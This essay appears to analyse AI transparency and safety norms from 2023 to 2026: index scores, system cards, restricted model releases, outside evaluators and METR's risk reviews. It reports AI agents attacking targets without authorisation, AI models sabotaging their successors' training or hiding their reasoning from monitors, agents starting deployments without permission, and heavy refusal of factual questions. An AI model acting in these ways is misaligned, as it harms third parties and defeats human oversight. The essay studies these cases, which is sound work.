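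Documents for frontier models cover danger much better than the original proposals, which hardly considered it. On other subjects, they often contain less than Mitchell and colleagues asked for. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it was withholding the model's size, its hardware and how it built the training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that six of 13 companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, did not adequately disclose any of four kinds of basic information about their main model, such as its architecture. Many of these companies publish model cards or technical reports, so they have adopted the practice of documenting models but choose for themselves what to include.

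### How the index works

Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton began the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023 to measure such gaps. "Foundation model" is Stanford's name for a general-purpose model that others can build on, a wider category than frontier models. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) lists 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about each developer's main model. Of these, 32 concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power; 33 concern the model itself, including its risks; and 35 concern its distribution and use. A developer gets one point for each question it answers adequately in public, up to a maximum of 100.

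Two researchers score every indicator separately and then settle their disagreements. In 2023 they agreed 85% of the time. The team sent each company its draft scores and gave it two weeks to object. All ten companies replied and eight contested particular scores, but they gained only 1.25 points on average.

The team has since changed its method twice. In 2023 it searched for public information itself. In 2024 it asked companies to submit reports answering all 100 questions and let them include unpublished information. It had proposed a report format that February in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), which gave sample entries from nine developers because no single company disclosed enough to complete a report. In 2025 it rewrote most of the questions. Only seven companies submitted reports that year, so the team compiled the other six itself, with help from an AI agent.

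| Edition | Developers | Mean | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | BigCode/Hugging Face/ServiceNow, 85 | Adept, 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | IBM, 95 | Midjourney and xAI, 14 |

OpenAI's 2025 score of 35, for its o3 model, shows how the index awards points. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford CRFM, the centre that hosts the index, lists each question with OpenAI's answer and the reason for the score. OpenAI earned a point for naming its web crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how website owners can block it. It earned no point for saying that its data came from public information, partners, and users, trainers and researchers, because the scorers could not tell exactly which collection methods this meant. It also gave no figure for computing power, though one rounded to a single digit, such as 5 × 10^25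 operations, would have earned the point.

The percentages that Wan and colleagues publish imply this breakdown:

| Subject of the indicators | OpenAI's points | Available |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1 | 20 |
| Computing power | 0 | 9 |
| Basic information about the model, and access to it | 0 | 8 |
| Capabilities | 1 | 4 |
| Risks, and safeguards in the model | 7 | 10 |
| Release | 5 | 8 |
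| Who uses the model and for what | 2 | 12 |
| Monitoring after release | 5 | 7 |
| Rules for users and for the model's behaviour | 6 | 9 |
| Safeguards in products built on the model | 5 | 5 |
| Training methods, cost, staffing and accountability | 3 | 8 |
| **Total** | **35** | **100** |

OpenAI scored well on the subjects closest to catastrophic risk and very badly on data and hardware. A low total therefore doesn't mean that a company hides its safety tests. Equal weighting makes the total an even poorer guide to safety disclosure, since a developer gains as much by naming its cloud provider as by publishing its risk evaluations. In the 2025 edition, a developer can also earn some points by explaining that it lacks the information and naming the company that has it.

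### What developers disclosed because the team asked

The best evidence that the index changed behaviour comes from 2024. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* that developers disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. A later version of the paper, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), counts 233 pieces of new information and estimates that they added 14.2 points to the mean score. That is roughly two-thirds of the mean's rise from 37 to 58.

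AI21 Labs and Writer, two smaller developers, published the carbon emissions from training their models for the first time. AI21 Labs also released the first model card for its model. The index probably prompted these disclosures, since the companies made them while filling in the team's own form. Some companies told the team that they had taken part because their customers wanted to know how transparent their products were. Commercial pressure therefore helped, though customers would have had less information to cite without the index.

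Some disclosures were easy to make. The average score on data labour, meaning the people companies pay to create or label training data, rose from 17% to 50%. Much of the increase came from companies stating that they didn't use outside workers. Among the 11 developers that made no such statement, the average was 36%.

If the index caused the changes, scores should have risen most where disclosure was easiest, and they mostly did. Scores for explaining how a model should behave rose from 23% to 69%. Scores on computing power rose from 17% to 51%, a more impressive gain because companies often treat such figures as trade secrets. But scores on access to training data fell from 20% to 7%. Companies face lawsuits over copyrighted and private material in their data, so they have little reason to reveal it for a point on an academic index. Scores on a model's effects on its users and on the economy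 also remained low, at 15%, partly because many developers don't have that information.

This pattern would also fit a general trend towards openness that stopped at anything legally risky. A better test compares companies that the researchers had already scored with companies they had not. Bommasani and colleagues describe an earlier case from face recognition, in which publicly naming companies seems to have led them to improve. In 2017 researchers found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii worked much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year later those three had narrowed the gap considerably, while systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had gaps about as large as the other three had started with.

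The 2024 index doesn't show the same effect. The six newly scored developers averaged 57.5, only about a point below the eight also scored in 2023. This suggests that bad publicity from the first edition mattered less than being asked directly, as both groups were. The comparison is rough, though, because companies could decline to take part, and Cohere and Inflection, which had both scored below the mean in 2023, did.

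The response also depended on the kind of company. Six developers appear in all three editions:

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |

(One passage of the 2025 paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the figures in the table fit the published mean.)

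Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gained about 7 points on average on the index in 2024, while all eight returning developers averaged a gain of 19. OpenAI changed only one answer, to explain that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate. The companies whose models matter most for catastrophic risk therefore responded least, apart from Anthropic, which greatly improved its disclosures about risk.

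### Why scores fell in 2025

Much of the drop from 58 to 41 may come from changes in the method rather than a decline in transparency. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The team adapted 36 from old ones and wrote 55 new ones, and it made several of the old questions harder. In earlier editions, for example, a developer could get a point for a vague list of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. The team also scored four companies for the first time, and all four were below the mean.

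The share of contacted companies that submitted reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Microsoft, which had taken part in 2024, declined to do so in 2025. Anthropic didn't write a report but commented at length on the one the Stanford team compiled. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they could disclose information that outsiders couldn't have found. Those companies may also be more open in general, so it's unclear how much of the drop in the mean score came from lower participation.

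Some of the decline was real, however. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and its emissions for the 2024 index but not for the 2025 one. The 2025 answers concern newer models, so the companies failed to repeat these disclosures rather than retracting them. Still, a disclosure norm is worth little if companies don't keep following it when they release new models.

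IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 under the harder questions, and it disclosed six things that no other company did. Writer's rose from 56 to 72. Both sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build products on it and so have reason to ask questions. IBM's example shows that a company can answer nearly every question and stay in business, but the frontier developers did not copy it. That gives some support to Amodei's view that companies follow the leaders in their own market. Frontier developers may also believe they have more to lose. Google told the team that figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors and bad actors work out its methods. Anthropic gave one standard reason for 27 of the 100 indicators, which was to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property.

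Wan and colleagues scored five companies from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five finished in the middle of the ranking. They suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one. Anthropic scored highest of the five and disclosed nearly everything that OpenAI did and more, so a safety-minded developer appears somewhat more open than its closest rival. But Anthropic scored zero on computing power and on the properties of its training data.

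The index did better on some questions that bear directly on catastrophic risk. From July 2023, companies promised the White House that they would protect their models' weights from theft. An earlier study that Wan and colleagues cite found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 such companies had published nothing about how they did this. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their measures, and the team says that some of them did so for the first time because of the index. The two studies covered different groups of companies, so the numbers don't measure a rate of improvement. But a small academic team got companies to explain how they were keeping a promise to the White House, which had apparently not followed up in public.

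Disclosure of risk testing remained uneven. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities, which are useful for marketing. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Five named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks.

### Models released before their documents

A system card is most useful when it comes out with the model, since users and critics can then see the risks before the model is widely used. Several developers have not done this. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model in March 2025 without a model card. After complaints from researchers and journalists, it published a short one about three weeks later. In August, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul.

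xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, also without a card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly, and xAI published a card the following month. The critics in this case included employees of frontier developers, who could compare xAI's conduct with what their own companies did. Their complaint carried some weight because their employers had already adopted the practice. In neither case does the order of events prove that criticism produced the card, as both companies may have intended to publish one eventually. At best, outside pressure shortened a delay, and people had already been using the models for weeks.

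Developers sometimes release a model without the usual documentation. Meta published a model card for Llama 4, but Wan and colleagues found no technical report. Meta's Llama 2 report had listed the kinds of harmful request the company considered when making the model safer, and Meta disclosed nothing comparable for Llama 4. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. While documentation was voluntary, developers could decide which of their models required it.

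### Which disclosures became law

California's SB 53 has since required large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, so that decision is no longer entirely theirs. A release like Grok 4's could now lead to a fine if the model and the company were large enough for the law to apply. The law's rules on risk thresholds, security, outside evaluators and incidents also overlap with questions in the 2025 index.

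The EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, using a template from its AI Office, and since August 2026 it has been able to penalise those that don't. California's AB 2013 has required generative AI developers to publish training data summaries since January 2026. Both laws cover training data, where the index had the least success. Developers had withheld this information partly to avoid lawsuits, a motive that a legal duty can outweigh but a low index score cannot.

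Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, also helped write the EU's code and the expert report behind SB 53. Wan and colleagues credit the first edition with influencing the EU's transparency requirements and a bill in Congress. This is their own account, but the index did give legislators an unusually specific list of what companies were and weren't disclosing. The 2025 edition's questions on data follow the EU's template, and its team expects the new disclosure duty to raise scores.

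Disclosing much of what the index covers is still voluntary. The EU's AI Act mostly requires developers to give information to regulators and other companies rather than the public, and its code of practice only encourages them to consider publishing more. A frontier developer can withhold the cost of training a model, and in 2025 only IBM and Writer disclosed theirs.

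## Norms that frontier developers started

Outsiders can request disclosures from a developer through an index or compel them by law, but some safety practices begin with a decision that only the holder of a model can make, such as keeping the model off the market or warning a government about what it can do. Anthropic and OpenAI made several such decisions in 2025 and 2026. These decisions are better evidence that developers set norms than Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy, which owed much of its design to METR.

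### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not make it generally available. The model was unusually good at finding zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. It had already found thousands, according to *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's description of the programme for sharing the model. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, could use it to secure important software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain such software, and later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

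It is hard to say how much the restriction cost Anthropic. The company gave up public sales of its best model, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, because it set the prices at which partners spent them ($25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output). Withholding a model as too dangerous to sell is also good publicity. InfoQ (2026) described a Reddit thread about whether the discussion was hype or marketing, in which commenters recalled GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019 and at first withheld over safety concerns. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) took the danger more seriously, and wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary because the software industry needed time to prepare.

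Anthropic did not invent restricted release, as GPT-2 shows, and outsiders had also proposed it. In its 2023 design for scaling policies, METR said developers should not deploy a model if they could not prevent its misuse. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended giving cyber defenders earlier or better access to powerful models than other users get, which is close to what Glasswing did. But neither organisation had a model like Mythos to restrict.

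OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. OpenAI may have followed Anthropic's example, but the resemblance alone doesn't show this, because OpenAI had its own history with GPT-2 and faced the same problem of powerful cyber capabilities.

The US government's reaction is much easier to trace to Anthropic, whose warning about Mythos had prompted the White House to rethink its hands-off approach. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of technology and science advisers, complained on a podcast that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks said this had worried everyone, but conceded there was some truth in it. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), which quotes Sacks, also reports that in June, the month Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Anthropic unveiled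 two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline within days to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them.

On 26 June OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration, about 20 at first, could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said that Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold and that it did not want this kind of government process to become the long-term default. So OpenAI restricted Sol because officials asked it to, rather than to match a competitor. On the same day the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, but kept its restrictions on Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer of the two.

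By July the administration was deciding who could join Glasswing and Daybreak, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on CNBC reporting. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. In just over three months, a practice that began as one company's decision had come largely under state control.

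This is strong evidence that a frontier developer can start a norm, and that it had to hold the model to do so. An outsider could have warned that such models were coming but could not have kept one off the market. Anthropic had much less say in what the norm became. It had persuaded officials that some models were too dangerous for general release, and they then applied that idea to a model it wanted to sell. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the administration was choosing who got access company by company, with no law or oversight. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert, said almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the action that shut down Fable 5.

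### Testing a competitor's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results in August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so that the other could see more of their underlying behaviour. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Claude to cooperate with simulated misuse, and OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy.

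Both companies had already released these models, so outsiders could have run many of the tests through ordinary access. ARC Evals and the British and American institutes had previously tested both companies' models. This exercise was new because each company let a direct competitor look for faults in its models and publish them. Each had to be willing to risk some embarrassment, and each could learn from tests the other had developed for its own use.

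The exercise doesn't seem to have made such exchanges easy. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote that people had tried sharing evidence privately between AI companies and found it very difficult, because giving detailed information to a competitor is socially and legally awkward. Companies learn about one another's safety work mostly from publications. Researchers at these companies told Cotra that they read their rivals' papers, system cards and risk reports for practical ideas, which supports Amodei's claim that published techniques spread. But the documents usually lack the detail needed to reproduce the work. Cotra proposes that outside investigators publish far more evidence. Cotra works at METR, which does such investigations, but the proposal would also help scientists outside AI companies.

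### The September pledges

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, with 1,171 signatories. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. They did not promise to slow down, and the letter said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to do so alone. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed but added that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

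What happened next took about four months:

- August: METR published an investigation into an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, among them the AI company Hugging Face.
- The weekend of 12 September: Amodei called for slower progress and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". Altman promised the same for OpenAI.
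- 29 September: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, reported.
- 15 October: Anthropic announced that a METR team had started to receive this access and would publish the results of its risk assessments.
- 16 November: OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors.
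- 30 November: Amodei outlined a federal law.

Amodei's September essay gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident. It did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not propose that companies stop training models. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

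Outsiders had proposed both parts of this earlier. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause on training the most powerful models. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense then because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He compares studying the dangers of such weak models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is a reasonable point about technical research, but Amodei also wants time for public deliberation, and legislators could have used extra time in 2023.

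The argument for letting evaluators inside companies is also older than Anthropic's pledge. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites earlier work by METR and others on why testing only the finished model is not enough. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is still using a model internally, for example if a misaligned model tries to sabotage the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on how well the company monitors its models and responds to bad behaviour, which a test of the model alone can't measure. METR published a version of this argument in January 2025, so outsiders had a well-developed case for deeper access at least 20 months before a leading developer promised it.

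Altman's promise followed Anthropic's pledge within days. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the promise as a response to the pledge, and the speed and similar wording make that very likely. This is probably the clearest case of one frontier developer copying another's safety commitment. It also fits the stronger version of the claim about developers, since a sensible outside proposal went largely unadopted until a developer championed it.

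But the timing doesn't fit Amodei's usual account of a race to the top. No company could have lost job candidates or customers over a practice that its rival had announced the same weekend. OpenAI had a more immediate reason to agree, because its own agents had just caused an incident that alarmed the field. METR's investigation, which Amodei cited in his essay, had helped explain that incident. An outside group therefore helped create the pressure, and Anthropic's offer then made it awkward for OpenAI to refuse. Without the incident, Altman might not have answered so quickly.

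Anthropic also took a risk by promising to show outsiders information that it normally keeps from competitors and the public. The promise would have meant little from a company with no sensitive models or training methods to show. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company was working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face and others.

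OpenAI has not yet kept its promise in full. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many AI safety researchers thought the November programme fell far short of what Altman had described. One of them, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and thought the assessors were good choices, but agreed that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment.

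Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier promise. The accord calls for independent auditors or evaluators, a much easier standard to meet than employee-like access. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord also leaves the companies to regulate themselves. Government involvement spread the general idea to six companies in under three weeks, but it may have given OpenAI a way to do less than it had promised.

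### Amodei's legislative proposals and the objections to them

By November, Amodei thought voluntary pledges had reached their limits. He proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace progress at the frontier. Under this law, the government could block risky training, and a developer with a much stronger model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He said Anthropic had already taken voluntary steps towards following the framework.

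Some of Anthropic's largest competitors agreed with the general direction. Altman and Elon Musk had responded favourably to the September essay, and *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded on the same day for strict limits. Sacks, however, called the November plan "regulatory capture".

Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the commercial race, had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. If everyone slows down together, the company in front can keep its lead. Amodei had listed among the benefits of coordination that developers would get time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

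Still, the plan would be an odd way to protect Anthropic from OpenAI or xAI, whose leaders had welcomed the call to slow down. It would also let officials block Anthropic's own training. A more plausible form of regulatory capture is all the large developers trying to keep out newcomers, who would find audits and delays harder to afford. But the framework that Anthropic published in June would apply only to companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research and development spending, so it would exempt most newcomers. The wording of a bill would matter more than these general principles, and Anthropic's leaked draft in October gave critics some reason for suspicion.

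Sacks had made a different objection in September that is harder to answer. Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* that he asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Companies can slow down to some extent without a law. Cotra noted that month that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that, to improve safety, they had slowed some of their reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

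However, a company that slows down alone risks falling behind rivals that don't, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its commitment to pause. The leading companies could agree to slow down together, but Amodei warned that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on limiting what they produce. Sacks is right that companies could do more alone, but this doesn't show that the industry could pace itself without the government's help.

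Few people in Washington seemed eager to give that help. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) reported in September that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. By late October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) was describing AI leaders as a growing political liability. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's November proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January and might pass a law. But *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that their leaders were responding at least partly to voters who had shown their unhappiness about AI in the midterm elections. A law passed for that reason would be due more to public opinion than to Anthropic's standing.

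### The cryptography warning

Within a week of Amodei's proposals, the government was acting urgently on a different warning from the same companies. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, working independently with unreleased models, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so correcting a programming mistake can't remove them. They do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that NIST has approved to withstand quantum computers.

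Both companies had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries, and restricted access to the findings. They also brought forward the date for moving their own systems to the new standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027. They said they were strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help people develop new attacks.

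The public learned about this in a confusing order. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced on 30 November that its models had found a theoretical attack on some post-quantum encryption. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical, and it was separate from the weaknesses in the joint statement. Two days later, the National Security Agency, citing private disclosures from AI companies, called for upgrades to be sped up immediately. Eight technology companies backed the call. On the same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the danger was, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. The joint statement was partly meant to calm people.

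The two companies coordinated their announcement, but neither copied the other's discovery. They applied an existing custom to discoveries made with unreleased AI models. For decades, security researchers have reported weaknesses privately before discussing them in public, so that defenders can fix a flaw before attackers learn about it. Outsiders had also already designed the remedy, and because NIST's standards existed, the government could tell people what to switch to.

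Commercial standing doesn't explain why officials responded so differently to the two warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI had the same standing when they asked for a slowdown, and a slowdown would probably have cost them more than upgrading their encryption. The cryptography warning concerned a specific danger to national security, came with findings that government experts could examine, and had an existing solution. The warning about Mythos shared the first two advantages. The request to slow down relied on a forecast about future models and meant asking a reluctant government to restrict a major industry.

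This suggests that governments listen to frontier developers mostly when the developers have evidence that nobody else has yet. Having the strongest models helps a company get such evidence first. A government institute with full access to the same models might have found the weaknesses too, and it would not have had a product to sell. But it would have needed that access before release and would have had to use the models for open-ended research. In their joint test of Claude in 2024, by contrast, the institutes had the model for only a limited period.

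## What outside evaluators are allowed to see and publish

Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses with unreleased models that their own staff could use freely. Outside evaluators can study such models only if a developer lets them in, and the developer's terms usually cover both what they may see and what they may publish. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR saw increasingly more of what happens inside Anthropic, but Anthropic also kept more of METR's evidence from the public.

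### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In a risk report, a developer argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low. Anthropic's pilot report, from summer 2025, assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic defined sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning the training data of its successors. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

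METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an unusually open process. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a critical review by one of its teams, samples of test data, and the evidence it used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds. METR interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, though it could not publish the answers.

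METR agreed that the risk was low. It was less sure than Anthropic that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning, because simple misaligned reasoning might not have shown up in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's comments. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems, and the final version listed 3 and 9.

Anthropic also asked METR to judge the redactions in the public version. METR considered how much they covered, whether the stated reasons were good, whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they hid anything relevant to METR's disagreements. It found that the redactions were small, that Anthropic had marked each one in place, and that they balanced the two interests reasonably. This is a sensible way to handle trade secrets, because someone outside the company has seen the details withheld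 from readers and can vouch for the rest.

The arrangement is useful only if the outside evaluator is willing to disagree with the developer, and METR has disagreed with Anthropic. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again after seeing the unredacted text, and found its evidence generally clear. Two months later, METR (2026) was much more critical of another Anthropic report, on the risks of AI systems automating AI research, which it thought did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about model use, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR's own research had also found that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

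The same report relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had not published, including its internal test suites. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. METR therefore checked less of the unpublished evidence than it had in 2025, even though this report depended on such evidence more.

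### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

METR's reviews assessed arguments that Anthropic had written. In February 2026 METR began a broader assessment of its own, on the danger from AI agents that developers use internally. It published the results in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026). The terms were as follows:

- Four companies took part: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.
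- Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers). Each also provided non-public information about the models' capabilities, its internal use and monitoring of AI, and its pace of progress.
- METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
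- No company had the right to approve or veto the public report. METR sent a draft a week before publication, as a notice, and made minor edits in response to comments.
- A company could leave silently at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information.
- A company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

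Overall, METR found that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small deployments without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

The lack of a veto was an improvement, since METR had previously needed companies' approval for some of its evaluation reports. But the companies' right to leave silently weakened this improvement considerably. Readers know that four companies stayed, but they can't tell whether a fifth joined and then withdrew because it disliked what METR was finding.

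METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and it admitted that this had affected the pilot's terms, such as silent exit, and smaller judgement calls, such as how hard to resist redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons of the companies' safety or capabilities.

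The lack of comparisons is a loss because a company has more reason to improve if customers, job candidates and legislators can see that a rival does better. METR had looked inside four competitors and was well placed to say which was the most careful, but it had good reason not to. One reader commented under METR's summary that an evaluator needs its relationship with a company more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right for most companies most of the time, though a public incident can temporarily reverse it.

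Still, METR benefited from being an outsider, as AISI had, because Google would have been very unlikely to show OpenAI the raw reasoning of its best internal model.

### The investigation at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets in the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. They were the only people outside the company who did. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the terms, which were narrow. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could pursue only seven questions that both sides had agreed on beforehand. They could not query the main model involved in the attack, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

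The researchers came from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that they used an estimated $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's own AI service and warned that this could weaken the investigation. Three people could not have examined the agents' activity in detail within six days without help from AI. But using OpenAI's service meant that the company supplied both the evidence and the tool for analysing it, and a model might overlook the kinds of misbehaviour it is prone to itself.

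OpenAI didn't have to let outside evaluators in. California's SB 53 didn't even require it to report the incident, because the law defines reportable incidents narrowly. OpenAI probably agreed because the victim was another company, which made the incident hard to keep quiet, and because an outside account would be more believable than its own. The investigation still had a large effect, as Amodei relied on it when he called for slower progress the following month.

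### What embedded evaluators may publish

When Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to admit embedded evaluators, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But in October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the talks.

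The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable, but both measures could weaken evaluations. Staff are less likely to admit to a safety problem while a colleague is watching. If the ban applied to whole organisations, no organisation could assess four companies at once, as METR did.

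Information about risk is often also a trade secret, as another person told Reuters. Knowing the computing power behind a model, for example, helps an evaluator judge how fast the company's models will improve, and would help a rival do the same. Anthropic lists computing power and training methods among the things it can't publish. Two days after the Reuters story, it announced that it would show evaluators such information and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Anthropic requires the evaluators to be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company they evaluate, but it also chooses them.

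Outside experts had already set stricter conditions. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed a system of audits based on deep access to companies' private information. The paper has 48 authors, none of whom lists a frontier developer as an employer. It recommends the following:

- Auditors should disclose their financial relationships.
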